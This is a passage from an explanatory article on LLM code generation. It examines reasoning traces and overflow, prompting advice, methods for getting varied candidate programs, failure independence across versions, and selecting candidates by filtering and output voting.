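The paired significance test compares the two outcomes for each task and counts only the tasks where they differ. If reasoning made no difference, about as many tasks would change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The gain on HumanEval Pro is about nine tasks, which would be significant if ten tasks were gained and one lost, but not if 15 were gained and six lost. A real gain of this size can therefore fail the test in a single run. Scores on HumanEval Pro were higher with reasoning in all five runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the mean gain is 2.3 to 8.5 points, so the improvement there is probably real. On MBPP Pro, the interval is −0.8 to 3.6 points, which includes zero.

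On BugsInPy, reasoning raised the number of bugs fixed from about 11 to 26 of the 328. Both scores are very low, partly because the model had to return a repaired function in one attempt, without running any code. The prompt contained the faulty function and usually a failing test. Coding agents work under much better conditions because they can search a project and run its tests.

The extra tokens led to few extra solutions. Based on the median trace, Qwen3-32B used about 60,000 thinking tokens for each additional task it solved on HumanEval Pro, and about 160,000 on MBPP Pro.

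Reasoning helps the same model far more on harder problems. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, tested seven open reasoning models with reasoning turned on and off. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's pass@1 by 25 points on contest problems from LiveCodeBench and by 30 points on those from CodeContests. On HumanEval+, MBPP+ and BigCodeBench, neither mode was consistently better across the seven models. Plans written by models not trained to reason also helped more on harder tasks.

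Twist and colleagues found that reasoning also raised the three Qwen3 models' scores on CRUXEval, by an average of 34 points. This benchmark involves no code writing. The model reads a short Python function and either predicts its output or finds an input that would produce a given output. Tracing a program takes many small steps, and a model that answers directly can't write them down.

### What the models write in their traces

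One HumanEval Pro task asks for a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. Qwen3-32B solved it with a 12-line program of 103 tokens, after 7,430 thinking tokens. According to *Does More Thinking Pay Off?*, the model used 1,175 of those tokens to understand the task, 1,496 to choose a method, 1,541 to draft code and 2,923 to revise it. It then wrote out the complete function within the trace in 84 tokens and checked it in another 211. The same number of thinking tokens would have been enough for about 70 more programs of that length, though someone would then have had to choose among them.

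To see whether other traces look similar, the researchers split 104 traces from Qwen3-32B and three other reasoning models into 3,943 segments and labelled each by its main purpose. When writing code, the models chose or planned an implementation in 43% of the segments, checked one in 34% and worked out what the task meant in 17%. After a stretch of checking, they went back to planning 60% of the time.

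Traces for bug fixing looked different. Models looked for the cause of the failure in 46% of segments, planned the repair in 37%, and checked a proposed fix in only 5%. The models couldn't run the tests, so this limited checking may be another reason for the low scores.

These percentages are rough. Two people labelling the same segments agreed on 69% of them before discussing their differences. To keep the work manageable, the researchers also left out traces longer than 3,000 tokens. This excluded more than half of Qwen3-32B's traces on each of HumanEval Pro and BugsInPy, including any in which the model struggled for a long time.

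### How much of a trace the program needs

If a model has already found its solution halfway through a trace, the second half is wasted. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* tests this with 3,464 stored traces, one per task from each of the four reasoning models. The researchers kept only the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a trace, added it to the task and had Qwen3-32B write the program. They turned reasoning off so that Qwen3-32B couldn't replace the missing part with new reasoning.

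The researchers also gave Qwen3-32B each complete trace and used those results as the control. Comparing with the original model's program instead would have mixed the effect of losing part of the trace with the effect of having a new program written, usually by a different model.

The figures for one model show why this matters. On BugsInPy, a 70-billion-parameter Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fixed 5.8% of the bugs itself. When Qwen3-32B wrote the repairs from three quarters of each trace, it fixed 6.2%, which looks as if cutting the trace had helped. But from the complete traces it fixed 6.8%, so the cut made the result slightly worse. (These differences amount to only a few bugs.)

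With half of each trace, no result differed significantly from the control, and the researchers conclude that about half of the reasoning can be removed. The table shows averages over the four source models, calculated from the published scores. The top row shows Qwen3-32B's score without any trace, from the separate on/off experiment.

| Part of the trace kept | HumanEval Pro | MBPP Pro |
|---|---|---|
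| None | 71.1% | 68.1% |
| First 25% | 73.7% | 66.9% |
| First 50% | 76.3% | 67.2% |
| First 75% | 77.7% | 67.9% |
| All | 78.1% | 68.3% |

On HumanEval Pro, the first half of the traces provides about three quarters of the total gain, and the last quarter adds almost nothing. The second half still adds nearly two points, so these results support a weaker conclusion than the one the researchers drew. The lack of significant differences is also weak evidence for their conclusion. For QwQ-32B, another Alibaba reasoning model, keeping only a quarter of the trace lowered the score from 79.3% to 72.4%, and even that loss wasn't significant after correcting for 180 tests. On MBPP Pro, the complete traces were hardly better than no trace, so the experiment can't show how much of a useful trace is needed there.

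Two other rules choose where to cut each trace based on its content, rather than cutting every trace at the same point. The first stops when the text starts to repeat itself. It rarely applied, removing only 2% to 6% of the reasoning in code writing. The second stops soon after the first complete function appears, and it removed 31% to 46%. This second rule lowered the score for Qwen3-32B's traces on HumanEval Pro from 76.8% to 73.8%, but raised the score for QwQ-32B's traces on MBPP Pro from 67.6% to 68.9%. The first draft of a function is sometimes good enough, though later revisions can fix errors in it.

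None of this saved thinking tokens, because the models had already written the full traces. To save tokens, the software has to stop the model while it is still reasoning.

### When the reasoning never reaches the code

The reasoning trace and the program share a model's maximum output length. If the trace uses all of it, the user waits a long time and gets no code. Twist and colleagues call this reasoning-trace overflow. They tested seven models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, allowed each about 32,000 tokens per task, and counted how often a model reached the limit before it finished reasoning.

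Overflow was generally rare on short functions, although NVIDIA's OpenReason-7B overflowed on 27.7% of the HumanEval+ and MBPP+ tasks. It was much more common on the contest problems, and for several combinations of model and benchmark it affected more than half of the tasks. Several models also overflowed often on the CRUXEval tasks that ask for an input, where the answer is very short, so long programs weren't the main cause. Larger Qwen3 models overflowed less often. The 8-billion-parameter model overflowed on 21.4% of tasks on average, while the 32-billion-parameter one almost never did outside the contest problems.

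In 94% of the overflows, the trace ended in a loop, defined as at least three repetitions covering at least 2,000 characters. Long reasoning is not itself a sign of a loop, since 99% of the traces that passed 16,000 tokens but still led to an answer contained none.

The sampling method may have made the loops more common. The researchers used a temperature of 0, so the model always picked the most probable token. Once a passage has repeated a few times, another repetition becomes the most probable continuation, and without random sampling the model keeps repeating it. At a higher temperature, some of the traces might have stopped looping, so the overflow rates may not apply to normal use.

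Overflow also makes it harder to compare scores with reasoning on and off. OLMo3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, scored about as well or better with reasoning off on several benchmarks. Its reasoning may still have helped, because a trace that never ends scores zero even if it contains a correct solution.

Twist and colleagues tried two kinds of limit. A soft limit is an instruction in the prompt, which the model may ignore. One version asked for brief reasoning, another for at most 8,000 tokens, and a third for a quick look at inputs, outputs, edge cases and design instead of step-by-step reasoning. The third cut Qwen3-8B's overflow from 21.4% to 3.6% with little change in accuracy. But that prompt and the request for brevity each lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 17 to 19 points, although that model had little overflow to begin with. Every prompt made OpenReason-7B overflow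 more often. CodeReason-7B, NVIDIA's model specialised for code, still overflowed on more than 45% of tasks under its best prompt.

A hard limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions. When the trace reaches a set length, the software inserts the marker that ends the reasoning, and the model has to write its answer from the reasoning so far. The researchers tried limits from 0 to 28,000 tokens. For most models, accuracy rose steeply over the first few thousand tokens and then levelled off, much as in the truncation experiment. A suitable limit raised CodeReason-7B's average score by almost 20 points over unlimited reasoning. OpenReason-7B did best with a limit of zero, while on the contest problems the larger Qwen3 models often kept improving as the limit rose.

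Hard limits also reduced how many tokens the models generated. Llama-R1-8B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, went from about 15,000 output tokens per task to 7,900. But these results use the best limit for each model, which the researchers picked after seeing the scores on the same tasks. Someone who had to set the limit in advance would probably gain less.

Inserting the marker also requires control over the software that runs the model, which users of hosted models usually don't have. Anthropic's hard cap covers thinking and the answer together, and the response stops when it reaches the cap. If the cap is too low, it causes the failure that the researchers' hard limit prevents.

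### Asking for more steps, or fewer

Asking for more or less reasoning can also change the length of a trace. *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2025) tested this on 100 BigCodeBench tasks, 14 of them from the hard subset, with six reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and QwQ. The prompt told each model to lay out its reasoning in numbered steps, and the models used 6.3 on average. These steps are closer to a written plan than to the thousands of tokens in a raw trace, so the study is weaker evidence about trained reasoning than its title suggests.

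When a model failed a task, the researchers ran the task again and asked for 10% to 100% more steps. Some of these attempts succeeded, but the number of successes didn't rise steadily with the number of steps. The two Gemini models did best on ordinary tasks with 50% to 60% more steps and DeepSeek-R1 with about 80% more, while Claude's results changed little. In one success, going from six steps to nine led the model to handle a missing file, an empty table and non-numeric columns, all of which it had neglected the first time.

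The gains may come from rerunning the model rather than from the extra steps. A model that fails a task once may well pass it the next time with the same number of steps, and trying ten different lengths gives it ten more chances. The right control would be ten reruns at the original length, which would serve the same purpose as the complete traces in the truncation experiment. Xue and colleagues also report that o3-mini could correct earlier errors when they ran it again without guidance, so some of the gains probably came from repetition alone.

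The researchers asked for fewer steps on tasks that a model had already solved. On ordinary tasks, programs often still passed with 10% to 30% fewer steps. In one case, cutting the plan from seven steps to four removed any mention of reading the input file or writing the output, and the program failed. On the hard tasks, most models stopped passing after a cut of only 10%. But each model had solved only two to five of the 14 hard tasks, so one or two failures are enough to make its pass rate drop sharply.

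The correlations on hard tasks have the same weakness. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking averaged 13.75 steps when it succeeded and 8.10 when it failed, but it succeeded only four times. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, by contrast, tended to succeed with fewer steps. Across all the tasks, the number of steps had almost no relation to success.

Omissions in the reasoning were more informative than the number of steps. Twenty-one graduate students read the reasoning for all 600 combinations of model and task and found it incomplete in 44.5% of cases, most often because it ignored edge cases such as missing files or empty inputs (32%). But incomplete reasoning was only weakly associated with failure, perhaps because a model can handle a case in the code without mentioning it in the reasoning.

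### What developers advise

OpenAI's advice on "think step by step" is the most direct. Its *Reasoning best practices*, written for the early o-series reasoning models, calls the instruction unnecessary and warns that it can sometimes hinder performance. OpenAI now files that page under older products, but its later guides go further. *Using GPT-5.5* recommends describing the desired result and the criteria for success, and leaving out step-by-step guidance unless the exact path matters. It says old prompts often spelled out the process because earlier models needed the help, and that doing so now can narrow the model's search for a solution.

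Anthropic also prefers a general instruction such as "think thoroughly" to a handwritten plan, saying that Claude's reasoning is often better than what a person would prescribe. It recommends asking for step-by-step reasoning only as a fallback when thinking is off. Some Claude models may decline to write out their reasoning in the answer.

Google is more willing to prescribe steps. Its *Thinking prompting guide* suggests starting with a general instruction and adding explicit steps if the first result is poor. For the o-series, OpenAI recommends trying without solved examples first, whereas Google's *Prompt design strategies* recommends always including some.

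Asking for reasoning in the prompt is still useful when a model runs with its built-in reasoning turned off. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1*, OpenAI supplied a prompt for GPT-5.1 with reasoning set to "none" that tells the model to plan extensively before each function call. In that mode the model is close to an ordinary one, so the evidence on ordinary models is the better guide to the prompt's effect.

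The companies give no coding scores to support this advice, but a few independent studies have tested it. In tests by Jin and colleagues, "Let's think step by step" barely changed GPT-5's score across 12 programming languages and lowered it on the Python benchmarks. Twist and colleagues tested a related instruction, Plan-and-Solve, which asks for a plan before the solution. It didn't consistently improve accuracy or reduce overflow across their seven reasoning models. These results agree with the advice that the instruction is unnecessary, but they are weaker evidence that it does harm.

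Developers now offer a setting in place of the instruction to reason. It is usually called effort or thinking level, and it controls how much the model reasons. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends starting at medium. The GPT-5.5 guide warns that higher effort can lead to overthinking and worse output when instructions conflict or the model has no clear stopping point. It advises raising the setting only after tests show a measurable gain. Using a prompt instead of the setting doesn't always work. Anthropic found that telling Claude Fable 5.2 to answer without deliberating didn't stop it from thinking at medium effort or above.

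## How to obtain candidates that differ

A second candidate helps only if the first is wrong and the second doesn't contain the same mistake. Suppose a model writes five versions of `busy_minutes`, the function that counts the minutes with at least one meeting. The variable names vary and one version uses a `while` loop, but all five mishandle a short meeting inside a long one. Together they are about as useful as one program, and they may even do harm, since five matching answers look more trustworthy than one.

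A sixth program could put every minute of every meeting into a set and return the size of the set:

```python
def busy_minutes(meetings):
    return len({m for start, end in meetings for m in range(start, end)})
```

A set holds each minute once, so this version can't have that bug. Its own weakness is that it would be slow and use a lot of memory if the times were in milliseconds. This kind of variety, in method and not just wording, makes extra candidates useful.

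### Why repeated samples look alike

Random sampling easily changes the wording of a program, but the samples often use the same method. *The Model Knows Another Way* (2026) reports that samples for a given problem usually concentrate on one strategy, although the model can produce others.

A model's candidates resemble each other partly because of post-training, the stage in which developers turn a model that only continues text into one that answers requests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to "typicality bias", meaning that the people who rate answers tend to prefer familiar ones, so the model learns to give the most typical answer. According to *PRISM* (2026), further training also stops improving the model once its attempts are all variants of one solution, because the rewards then carry little new information.

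*Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) applied this argument to programming early on. Models with post-training did much better than the same models without it when each wrote one program, but in many cases the advantage disappeared when each wrote many. The paper proposed a method called PlanSearch, which searches over plans in plain language before writing any code.

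### What to ask for

The table paraphrases the requests that produce several candidates.

| Method | Request | Model calls for five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | "Write a correct, efficient solution." | 5, in parallel |
| Higher temperature | The same request with a higher setting | 5, in parallel |
| Listing | "Write several different solutions." | 1 |
| Verbalized sampling | "Write five possible solutions and state the probability of each." | 1 |
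| Iterative request | "These solutions are already known. Write one that takes a fundamentally different approach." | 5, one after another |
| Plans first | "List five different methods", then, for each, "Write a program that uses this method." | 6 |
| Different models | "Write a correct, efficient solution", sent to five models | 5, in parallel |

Sampling candidates independently is the simplest and quickest method, but the model writes each one without seeing the others. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common everywhere in the program, including places where only one token is right. Some commercial models don't let users change the temperature.

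When a model writes several programs in one list, the earlier programs are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. A reasoning model also reasons only once for the whole list. This saves tokens, but if the model misreads the task while reasoning, every program may contain the same error. An iterative request lets the model reason again for each program, but each program has to wait for the previous one, and the prompt gets longer every round.

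Verbalized sampling asks the model for a list of answers with a probability for each, and software can then draw one at random according to those probabilities. The idea is that a model typically gives its most likely answer when asked for one, but a range of answers when asked for a distribution. The model writes the probabilities as text, so they may not match how often it would produce each answer.

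It isn't clear that asking for probabilities adds much to asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two prompts on non-programming questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers per question, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the range when told to list them all and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

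### Counting distinct algorithms

Jangra and Muresan (2026) ran the largest test of these methods on code, using *DivAlgo*, a benchmark whose test set has 1,000 contest problems, each with about 26 correct human solutions in C++. They had 24 models write 50 programs per problem, discarded the wrong ones, and measured how varied the rest were.

Their measure is the Vendi score, which gives an effective number of distinct algorithms. A small trained model compares every pair of programs and rates their similarity. The ratings form a square table, which is divided by the number of programs n. The score is then

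Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table, a set of numbers that add up to one. If the programs fall into groups that are identical inside and completely unlike one another, the eigenvalues are just the groups' shares. Five copies of one algorithm score 1, and five unrelated algorithms score 5. Four copies of one algorithm and a single example of another have shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and score 1.65. The result is below 2 because the second algorithm is rare.

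The human solutions scored 14.27 for variety on average. The most varied model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, although it had about 43 correct programs per problem. When Jangra and Muresan reduced both sets to the same size, the scores were 13.29 and 4.18, so the model's score was about 31% of the human score.

They then tried other ways of sampling with three open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 and the small E4B and 31-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 4. "Verbalized" here means ten requests, each for five programs. "Iterative" means ten separate chains of five programs, in which the model was given the earlier programs in that chain and had to find a different approach. The table gives the Vendi score at equal pool sizes, with the share of correct programs in brackets.

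| Method | Phi-4 | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, temperature 0.2 | 1.85 (33.5%) | 3.46 (44.9%) | 3.42 (76.9%) |
| Independent, temperature 0.8 | 3.22 (31.4%) | 4.23 (44.7%) | 4.14 (76.8%) |
| Independent, temperature 1.2 | 3.73 (27.6%) | 4.71 (43.3%) | 4.58 (76.4%) |
| Verbalized | 3.60 (22.7%) | 5.79 (38.4%) | 7.45 (73.0%) |
| Iterative | 4.16 (24.0%) | 6.18 (44.5%) | 8.83 (74.2%) |

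The iterative request more than doubled the variety of candidates from the strongest of the three models and lowered its accuracy by less than three points. Phi-4's variety increased much less, and its accuracy fell by more than seven points. Setting Phi-4's temperature to 1.2 produced about half that increase in variety and about half that drop in accuracy.

Pooling independent samples from all 24 models gave a score of 6.69, well below the 8.83 that the larger Gemma reached alone. Different models tend to produce the same approaches most often, and these are usually popular with people too (correlation about 0.7). Combining the iterative and other varied outputs of all three open models raised the score to 9.53, a small gain for three times as much generation.

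Iterative requests still produced less variety than human programmers did. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct programs from both sources, 25 programs from the larger Gemma had 70.5% of the variety of 25 human programs. The comparison favors humans, though, because 25 human programs usually come from many people, and one person asked for 25 solutions to the same problem might not match that variety either. Jangra and Muresan also selected problems for which they had found two human solutions that differed.

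The small model's similarity ratings are also only a rough guide. Six large models judged whether pairs of programs used the same algorithm. The small model correctly ranked a pair judged different against a pair judged alike about 73% of the time. It also rates recursive and iterative versions of the same algorithm as slightly different, so some of the measured variety is style. That probably raises the human score most, because people's habits differ.

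Verbalized sampling can also produce far fewer correct programs than independent sampling. In a separate test with ten programs per problem, the small Gemma averaged 3.3 correct programs with verbalized sampling and 8.0 with independent samples. Its accuracy in the main experiment fell by only about six points, so it probably often returned fewer than the five programs requested.

### More variety without more solved tasks

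The Vendi score covers only correct programs. A user needs just one correct program, so variety among correct programs doesn't help them. They benefit when variety turns a failed task into a solved one, and those gains are tiny in Jangra and Muresan's data.

One measure close to coverage is the number of the 1,000 problems that had at least two correct programs among the 50. Switching from independent samples to iterative requests raised this number from 913 to 920 for the larger Gemma, while the variety of its correct programs doubled. The number rose from 692 to 707 for the smaller Gemma and fell from 618 to 604 for Phi-4. Temperature made a bigger difference to Phi-4 than the switch did, with 538 such problems at 0.2, 618 at 0.8 and 587 at 1.2.

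A comparison with five responses per problem gave no better result, although different approaches might matter more with five candidates than with fifty. In *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses*, Troshin, Saparina and colleagues (2025) tested parallel, listed and iterative requests on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used five Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters and measured variety as the share of distinct arithmetic steps in a set of solutions.

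With parallel requests, 31% to 48% of the steps were distinct, compared with 56% to 80% for iterative requests and 56% to 65% for lists. The figures for lists are too high, because the prompt didn't say how many solutions to write and the models stopped after two to four. Smaller sets score higher on this measure even when the solutions don't differ, since two identical solutions have 50% distinct steps and five have 20%.

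Average accuracy usually fell by no more than four points, but it fell much further in two cases. Iterative requests lowered Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 94% to 73%, and lists lowered the 4-billion-parameter thinking model's from 89% to 73%. Some of these losses may come from answers that the software couldn't parse.

Troshin and colleagues emphasise the gain in variety from iterative requests and lists, but parallel requests were the most likely to produce at least one right answer for all five models. They did so 93% to 96% of the time, compared with 83% to 92% for iterative requests and 79% to 94% for lists. School mathematics is an unfavourable test of those two methods, because the models nearly always succeed and asking for something different mostly pushes them away from a method that works. The same can happen on easy coding tasks. An iterative request makes more sense when there is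 some reason to think the first program is wrong.

### Choosing the method before the code

Another approach is to have the model choose several methods first and then write one program for each. A list of methods is short, so the model can compare them before it writes any code, and the coding requests can then run in parallel.

In *Sketch-and-Verify*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) obtain different candidates by having a small, cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, list distinct algorithmic strategies and write a program sketch for each, with gaps to fill in later. They present the method as a way for someone limited to a small model to use a little more computing time, and say it isn't a general improvement in accuracy.

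Models can be trained to use the same division of labour. In *Cast a Wider Net*, Li, Banerjee and Che (2026) jointly train a planner that proposes a set of alternative methods and a solver that attempts one program per method. The aim is for at least one attempt in the set to succeed. This addresses the problem with prompting for variety, which favours different methods whether or not they are any good.

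A plan only helps if the program follows it. Jangra and Muresan tested this by giving models a short description of a human solution's approach, such as "greedy, prefix sum, vector". When the description matched the approach the model preferred anyway, about 94% of the programs followed it. When it named the other approach, only 35% of the programs used that approach, up from 15% without the description.

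Telling the larger Gemma which approaches to use was also less effective than repeatedly asking it for something different. The comparison used problems with two fundamentally different kinds of human solution and measured how often ten programs included both. Independent samples did so on 28% of the problems, programs written from supplied descriptions on 47%, and programs from iterative requests on 61%. Ten other human programs did so on 70%. The model may be unable to reconstruct an unfamiliar solution from a description of a few labels, whereas with iterative requests it can pick an alternative that it knows how to write.

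Requesting an algorithm by name works much better on textbook tasks. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) made a total of 120 requests to three models, each for a specific, well-known algorithm. All 120 programs passed the tests, and 118 used the requested algorithm. For a standard task, a programmer who knows the options can therefore get different candidates by naming a different algorithm in each request.

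### Irrelevant words that change the algorithm

Narula and colleagues mainly studied what happens when the prompt doesn't name an algorithm. In 46,535 trials on 11 tasks with 15 model configurations, they kept the task the same and changed a phrase next to it. For example, a program that visits every node of a tree can call itself repeatedly (recursion) or keep its own list of nodes still to visit. Across all the models, 89% of the programs used recursion when the prompt stressed readability, and none did when it stressed saving memory. Both kinds of program passed the tests.

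Some cues made the code worse. When the prompt described the work as a prototype, 70% of programs for evaluating arithmetic expressions used Python's `eval`, compared with 6% when it mentioned a job interview. `eval` is a shortcut that runs any text as code, so it is unsafe with untrusted input. Telling GPT-5 to act as a computer science professor led it to attempt an advanced method for Fibonacci numbers in four of five runs, and all five programs failed. GPT-5 got that method right in all five runs when the prompt asked for it by name.

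Even cues with no bearing on the task, such as team names and colour themes, shifted the share of the most affected algorithm by 26 percentage points on average, though the median was zero, so at least half of the cases showed no change. The average also needs caution because each condition had five runs per model, so a single odd run moves a share by 20 points, and because the researchers recorded the largest difference between any two cues. Chance explains part of the effect, since repeated runs of the same prompt at temperature 0 produced more than one algorithm in about a sixth of the conditions. Meaningful cues caused shifts of 67 points on average, which is too large to be due to chance alone.

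The surrounding text can therefore bias all the candidates the same way. Five samples from the same project share its system prompt, file names and imports. Irrelevant details may also narrow the choice. On the Fibonacci task, the most common algorithm accounted for 35% of programs with no added cue and 68% to 84% with a meaningless identifier. Changing the stated priority between requests, say from speed to memory to readability, is an easy way to reduce this bias. Narula and colleagues didn't test whether doing so solves more tasks, and they advise naming the algorithm wherever the choice matters.

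### Whether different programs fail on different inputs

Engineers faced the same question long before language models. In the 1970s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of the same program, and a computer runs them all and takes the majority answer. If the versions fail independently, two that each fail on one input in a thousand will both fail on only one in a million. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with 27 programmers from two universities, who worked without contact. Their programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

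In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with coding agents, using the original task, a missile-launch decision based on radar points. Five agent systems with 23 models wrote 69 programs in Pascal, Python and Rust, and 48 of them passed a 200-case entry test. On a million further random inputs, 27 of the 48 never failed. But 429 of the inputs made at least two programs fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

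Most of the failing programs made the same geometry mistake. The task requires the smallest circle containing three points, but many programs computed the circle through all three. For a long, flat triangle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter, and the circle through all three corners is much bigger. Changing the programming language didn't remove the error. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed somewhere, 81 of 146 failed on exactly the same inputs.

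Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut average failures from 387 to 131 per million. Over half of the original 387 came from a single bad program with 10,469 failures, which two better programs could outvote. Majority voting couldn't correct the shared geometry mistake when two of the three programs had it, and the worst trios still failed 419 times.

Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) compared language models with people directly in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*. They used three contest tasks, thousands of human programs written before language models existed, and thousands more from 14 models. They counted a pair of programs as failing only if both failed on the same input. This is coverage applied to single inputs, and it assumes someone can tell which output is right. The table shows, for two of the tasks, how many times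 less often a pair failed than a single program.

| Pair | 3n+1 task, single programs fail 1 time in 10,000 | Factovisors task, single programs fail 1 time in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 | 212 |
| Two model programs | 3,345 | 119 |
| One human, one model | 6,342 | 407 |
| If failures were independent | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Pairs of one human-written and one model-written program did best on both tasks, because the two kinds of program tended to fail on different inputs. The researchers warn that the exact ratios are fragile. They discarded the less reliable programs step by step to reach such low failure rates, so the result depends on the few faults that were left.

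On the third task, printing the prime factors of a factorial, pairing two model programs made at the same temperature reduced failures by a factor of only about 1.15. The commercial models' programs failed often on 98 of the 99 inputs, while human-written programs mostly handled them correctly. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models missed some requirement, such as the exact output format. If so, thousands of programs from many different models were based on the same misreading of the task.

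A higher temperature reduced shared failures on the other two tasks but also produced fewer usable programs. On Factovisors, the number of programs that ran and passed at least one test fell from 3,723 at a temperature of 0.5 to 1,964 at 1.5.

Three tasks are too few to show what is typical. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 contest problems, using five programming languages and three prompts. After removing programs that failed three basic tests, the study took the majority result of several programs and compared the gain with the gain expected if the programs failed independently.

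A single program was fully correct 88% of the time and a majority vote of five 91%, which is 44% of the possible gain. When all five programs came from the same model, the share was only 24%. Mixing languages mattered less, with a share of 37% within one language and 44% across several. Almeida and colleagues found much larger benefits from mixing languages, but they studied programs that almost never fail, where a few remaining faults have a large effect. The broader study is the better guide to ordinary use.

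Varying the prompt made almost no difference. Nogueira and colleagues tried a plain request, a request for step-by-step reasoning and a request for an unconventional solution, and mixing the three raised the share only from 42% to 44%. This seems to conflict with the large effect of iterative requests on variety, but a model asked for an unconventional solution isn't shown its other programs, so it may well produce the same solution every time.

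Programs can also fail on different inputs for the same reason. In one problem about connected values on a grid, 34 partly correct programs showed 16 patterns of failure. Most of them had the same fault: they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged. Counting patterns of failure therefore overstates how many different ideas the programs contain.

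Adding a second model also has a drawback, because the weaker model contributes more wrong programs. The most reliable pairing in the study, GPT-4.1-mini with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, was fully correct 97% of the time under majority voting, compared with 98% for GPT-OSS alone.

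## Choosing a program by running the candidates and comparing results

Reading every candidate takes time, so researchers have mostly tried to have software run the programs and choose one. Some methods check the programs against examples that came with the task. Others compare the programs' outputs with one another, or use tests a model wrote.

### Filtering on the examples in the task

Many tasks come with an example or two, such as "for the meetings (0, 30) and (20, 50), return 50". A filter runs every candidate on the example inputs and discards any program that crashes or returns the wrong output. If several programs pass, the filter picks one at random.

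AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, generated a huge number of programs for each problem, so it depended on filtering out those that failed the problem's example tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that this filter removed about 99% of the programs, which could still leave tens of thousands. On about a tenth of the problems, no program passed the example tests.

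AlphaCode then ran the surviving programs on additional test inputs, written by a second model trained to generate them, and grouped programs with identical outputs into clusters. It took one program from each cluster, starting with the largest. The reasoning is that correct programs tend to behave the same and so end up together, while incorrect ones can be wrong in many different ways.

Filtering programs with a single example can work better than a more sophisticated method. Chen, Zhang and colleagues gave code-davinci-002 one example for each CodeContests problem and sampled 1,000 programs per problem. A single program solved 1.0% of the problems, and for 15.2% at least one of the 1,000 was correct. Keeping only the programs that passed the example and picking one of them at random solved 9.9%. Their method, CodeT, which uses tests written by the model, solved 3.2% without the filter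 and 9.6% with it. On easier problems from the APPS collection, CodeT did better than the filter (47.3% against 43.6%), and the two together solved 49.6%.

In the meetings task, though, an example without overlapping meetings would let through every program that mishandles overlaps.

### Voting on outputs

Without examples, or with many survivors, the software can hold a vote. The vote compares what the programs return, not their text:

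1. Take the candidates and a set of test inputs. The inputs need no expected outputs, and a model can write them.
2. Run every candidate on every input and record the outputs.
3. Group the candidates whose outputs match on all the inputs.
4. Return a program from the largest group.

Suppose a model writes five programs for `busy_minutes`, and the task includes no example. Programs A, B and C misread the task as asking for the total length of the meetings. Apart from wording, all three are

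```python
def busy_minutes(meetings):
    return sum(end - start for start, end in meetings)
```

D merges overlapping meetings before adding up their lengths, and E collects the minutes in a set. Both are correct. The programs return the following on six inputs:

| Meetings | A, B and C | D and E (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 30) | 30 | 30 |
| (0, 30), (60, 90) | 60 | 60 |
| (0, 30), (30, 60) | 60 | 60 |
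| (0, 30), (20, 50) | 60 | 50 |
| (0, 60), (10, 20) | 70 | 60 |

The vote goes three to two for the wrong program.

Voting is a special case of minimum Bayes risk selection, a method that researchers first used for tasks such as machine translation. Nobody knows which candidate is correct, so the method treats each one in turn as if it were, and picks the program that agrees best with all of them on average:

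chosen program = the y with the highest value of (1/N) Σ U(y, y′)

The sum runs over all N candidates y′, and U measures how similar two programs are. A "hard" U is 1 if two programs agree on every input and 0 otherwise, which gives the plain vote. A "soft" U is the share of inputs on which they agree. In the example, A scores (3 + 2 × 4/6) / 5, or 0.87, and D scores (2 + 3 × 4/6) / 5, or 0.80. The soft vote therefore also picks A, which is wrong. This always happens when there are only two groups and the larger one is wrong.

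A soft vote is useful when good programs differ over a detail. Suppose only A and B misread the task, and the other three handle overlaps correctly but each return a different value for an empty list (0, `None` or −1). A hard vote picks A or B, because they are the only two programs that agree everywhere. A soft vote gives the program that returns 0 a score of 0.80 and each of the other four 0.73, so it picks the fully correct program.

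Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, tested the soft vote, which they call Functional Majority Voting. They first discard any program that crashes or runs out of time on any input. They generated 64 programs per problem with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small Alibaba model. On average, a single program solved 30.8% of LiveCodeBench problems. The program chosen by the vote was correct on 41.2%, and at least one of the 64 was correct on 48.9%, so voting achieved more than half of the possible gain. With only 32 programs, the vote still exceeded 40%. These results are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the inputs of the benchmark's hidden tests, though not the expected outputs. A user would have to find or generate suitable inputs.

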